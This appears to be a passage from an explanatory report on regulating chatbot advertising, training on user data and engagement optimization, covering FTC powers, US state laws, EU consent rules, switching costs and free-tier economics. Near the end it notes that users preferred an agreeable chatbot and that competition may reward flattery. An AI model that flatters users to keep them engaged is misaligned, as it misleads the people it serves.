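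Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors can sue a listed company over misleading statements in its prospectus, but the listing gives users no right to keep their old terms. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. Public accounts should show advertising income once it is large enough to matter to investors, but they would show much less about training or engagement optimization.

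### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to them or to competition.

In February 2024, the FTC applied these rules to AI training. It warned that a company may break the law if it starts training AI on customers' data or sharing it with others, and discloses this only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

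Suppose a provider collects chats in January under a promise not to train on them, then changes its policy in June. If it tells people clearly, it can probably train on chats from July onward, but it needs people's agreement to use the January chats. Anthropic's 2025 change mostly avoided the question of old chats because it applied only to new conversations and to old ones that people chose to resume.

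Settling an FTC case over such a violation can cost a company little. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC guidelines on using consumer data for new AI projects* (2024) describes the 2004 settlement with Gateway Learning, which sold reading programs. The FTC alleged that the company had rented out customers' information despite promising not to and then, without telling them, rewritten its privacy policy to allow sharing. Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The genetic testing company 1Health.io paid $75,000 in 2023 to settle allegations that included changing its privacy policy retroactively.

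The FTC has a stronger remedy for misuse of training data, which is to make a company delete the models it trained. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. An AI company that had to delete a leading model could lose billions of dollars of research. Deletion would also deal with data already used in training, which a user can't remove by opting out later.

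VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the FTC's 2024 warning late, citing an update Google had made in July 2023. The warning is also narrow, because it doesn't stop a company from training on new chats after proper notice or from introducing clearly labeled ads.

On October 14, 2026, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic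 executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

The investigation mainly concerns safety incidents, and the FTC hasn't publicly objected to either company's ads or training policies. But its powers cover misleading claims and how companies charge. Unlike outsiders, it could use internal documents to check whether OpenAI's teams really avoid optimizing for time spent.

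An FTC study that began in September 2025 is more relevant to engagement optimization. The FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information about how their chatbots affect children. The study also covers how the companies make money from chatbots and share data (Swift and Miller, 2025, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*). It has no specific law enforcement purpose, and such studies can take years (Claims Journal, 2025).

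### What states have enacted

Utah has one of the most direct laws on chatbot advertising. Since May 2025, it has barred companies that offer mental health chatbots from using what people type to choose ads or customize how they appear, except for ads for the chatbot itself. The chatbot must label any ad and disclose who is paying for it. The law also bars these companies from selling or sharing users' messages, with some exceptions. The law covers chatbots that people would reasonably expect to provide therapy, so it probably doesn't apply to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, even though many people also discuss their mental health with it.

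California law lets people stop businesses from selling their personal information or sharing it for ads based on their activity across different businesses. This right could cover some of the purchase data that online stores send to OpenAI. It probably doesn't stop OpenAI from using its own users' chats to choose ads, because that data stays within one company.

California and New York also regulate companion chatbots. During a continuing conversation, California requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York requires operators to remind users just as often that the companion isn't human. These rules would affect very few sessions. Even the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial would probably never have seen a three-hour reminder. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage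 people to keep chatting, but lawmakers removed that part.

### Consent in Europe

In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data even if it never promised not to use it. It can ask for consent, which people must be able to refuse freely and withdraw as easily as they gave it. It can also rely on its "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who then have a right to object. If someone objects, the company must stop using their data for direct marketing, but it can continue other uses, such as training, if it has compelling reasons.

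In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Facebook couldn't rely on legitimate interests to personalize ads without consent. It added that people who refused should be able to get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee." That November, Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between accepting personalized ads and paying at least €9.99 a month for a version without ads, an arrangement known as "pay or consent."

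In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users either pay or consent to having their data combined. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest online platforms, known as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must get consent before combining someone's data from different services, and must offer those who refuse an equivalent version that uses less of their data. The Commission found that Meta hadn't offered such a version, so people who didn't want to pay had no real choice.

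The fine was about half a day of Meta's 2024 revenue, although the law allows up to 10% of a year's revenue. It covered the period from March 2024 until November 2024, when Meta added a free option with less personalized ads. Meta appealed, and the Commission continued to examine the new option. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta would change the choice again in January 2026. Users could agree to full personalization or share less data and see less personalized ads, both for free.

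The decision allows Meta to show ads, including personalized ads to people who agree to them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a gatekeeper when the Commission made the decision. If the same test applied to OpenAI, its setting for turning off personalized ads would help its case, because people who turn them off keep the same service. Letting people turn off all ads in exchange for fewer free messages would be a poor substitute, because they could use the service less.

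European law seems to affect what companies introduce in Europe, since Meta and OpenAI both held back some of their ad personalization there at first, though this may turn out to be only a delay. Europe differs less from the United States on training, because a company that relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis can offer an objection form that works much like an opt-out.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior and cause significant harm. A teaser that keeps someone chatting for another minute or two would hardly meet that standard, so most engagement optimization is probably still legal.

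### Can users leave?

A user can escape bad terms if another provider offers better ones and switching isn't too much trouble. Suppose someone would need three hours to teach a new chatbot what ChatGPT remembers about their work, and values that time at $20 an hour. Switching would cost them $60, or $5 a month over a year. OpenAI could make its service worth almost $5 a month less to them before they would gain by leaving.

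Rivals try to make switching easier. Anthropic, for example, provides a prompt that people can paste into their old chatbot to get a list of what it has stored about them, which they then paste into Claude. But people also stay out of habit. Economists led by Hunt Allcott tested this with web search in 2025. When they made Google users actively choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. But among people who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep using it afterward, so many had apparently misjudged it before trying it.

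Casual users with years of stored conversations may find it harder to leave than developers do, and they are also the ones who see ads. The FTC made a similar point in 2024, when it warned that users may have no recourse if a company attracts them with privacy promises and then breaks those promises.

Competition probably works best against advertising, since people notice ads and can switch to Claude or Gemini to avoid them. It works less well against training on user data, because most large providers have similar defaults for personal accounts. It may even encourage companies to optimize for engagement. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the agreeable chatbot, so a company that made its chatbot less flattering could lose users to one that didn't.

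Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give people another alternative if a provider changes its terms. At the launch prices of DeepSeek's R1 ($0.55 per million tokens read and $2.19 per million written), ten short questions a day would cost about 66 cents a month, not counting any hidden reasoning tokens. Another company could therefore offer a simple chatbot without ads for a dollar or two a month. People who run a model on their own computer can also keep their chats private.

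Few people run open models themselves, partly because the strongest ones are too large for a home computer. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. People who use a hosted version have to accept the host's terms, which may include training or ads. The best open models are also some months behind the leading ones. That gap matters little for recipes but a lot for difficult coding, so being able to switch to an open model protects casual users from worse terms more than it protects heavy users.

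### Would strict limits on ads shrink free access?

Companies that sell ads argue that a ban would hurt people who can't pay the most. At its early December pace, advertising would bring OpenAI $3 billion a year, enough to cover most of the estimated $3.6 billion cost of serving free users. Without that income, OpenAI might give free users weaker models or fewer messages. In the model by Ji and colleagues, a provider with ads may serve people it would otherwise leave out, which supports the companies' argument.

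Limits on personal data would cost much less than a ban on ads. A 2020 study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that web ads sold for 52% less when the viewer had opted out of behavioral targeting. If OpenAI lost the same share, its ads would still bring in about $1.4 billion a year, and the shortfall on free users would rise from $0.6 billion to about $2.2 billion. That is around 4% of its annualized revenue in October. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a question about mattresses already shows what the person wants.

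Even after a complete ban, OpenAI would have reason to keep a free tier, because it brings in future subscribers. If each new subscriber earned it a profit of $15 a month, OpenAI would need about 17 million more to replace the $3 billion, or 1.5% of its current free users. New subscribers would be hard to find in countries where $20 is a large part of a month's wages. But advertisers also pay less to reach people in those countries, so a company that depends on ads has less reason to offer generous free access there.
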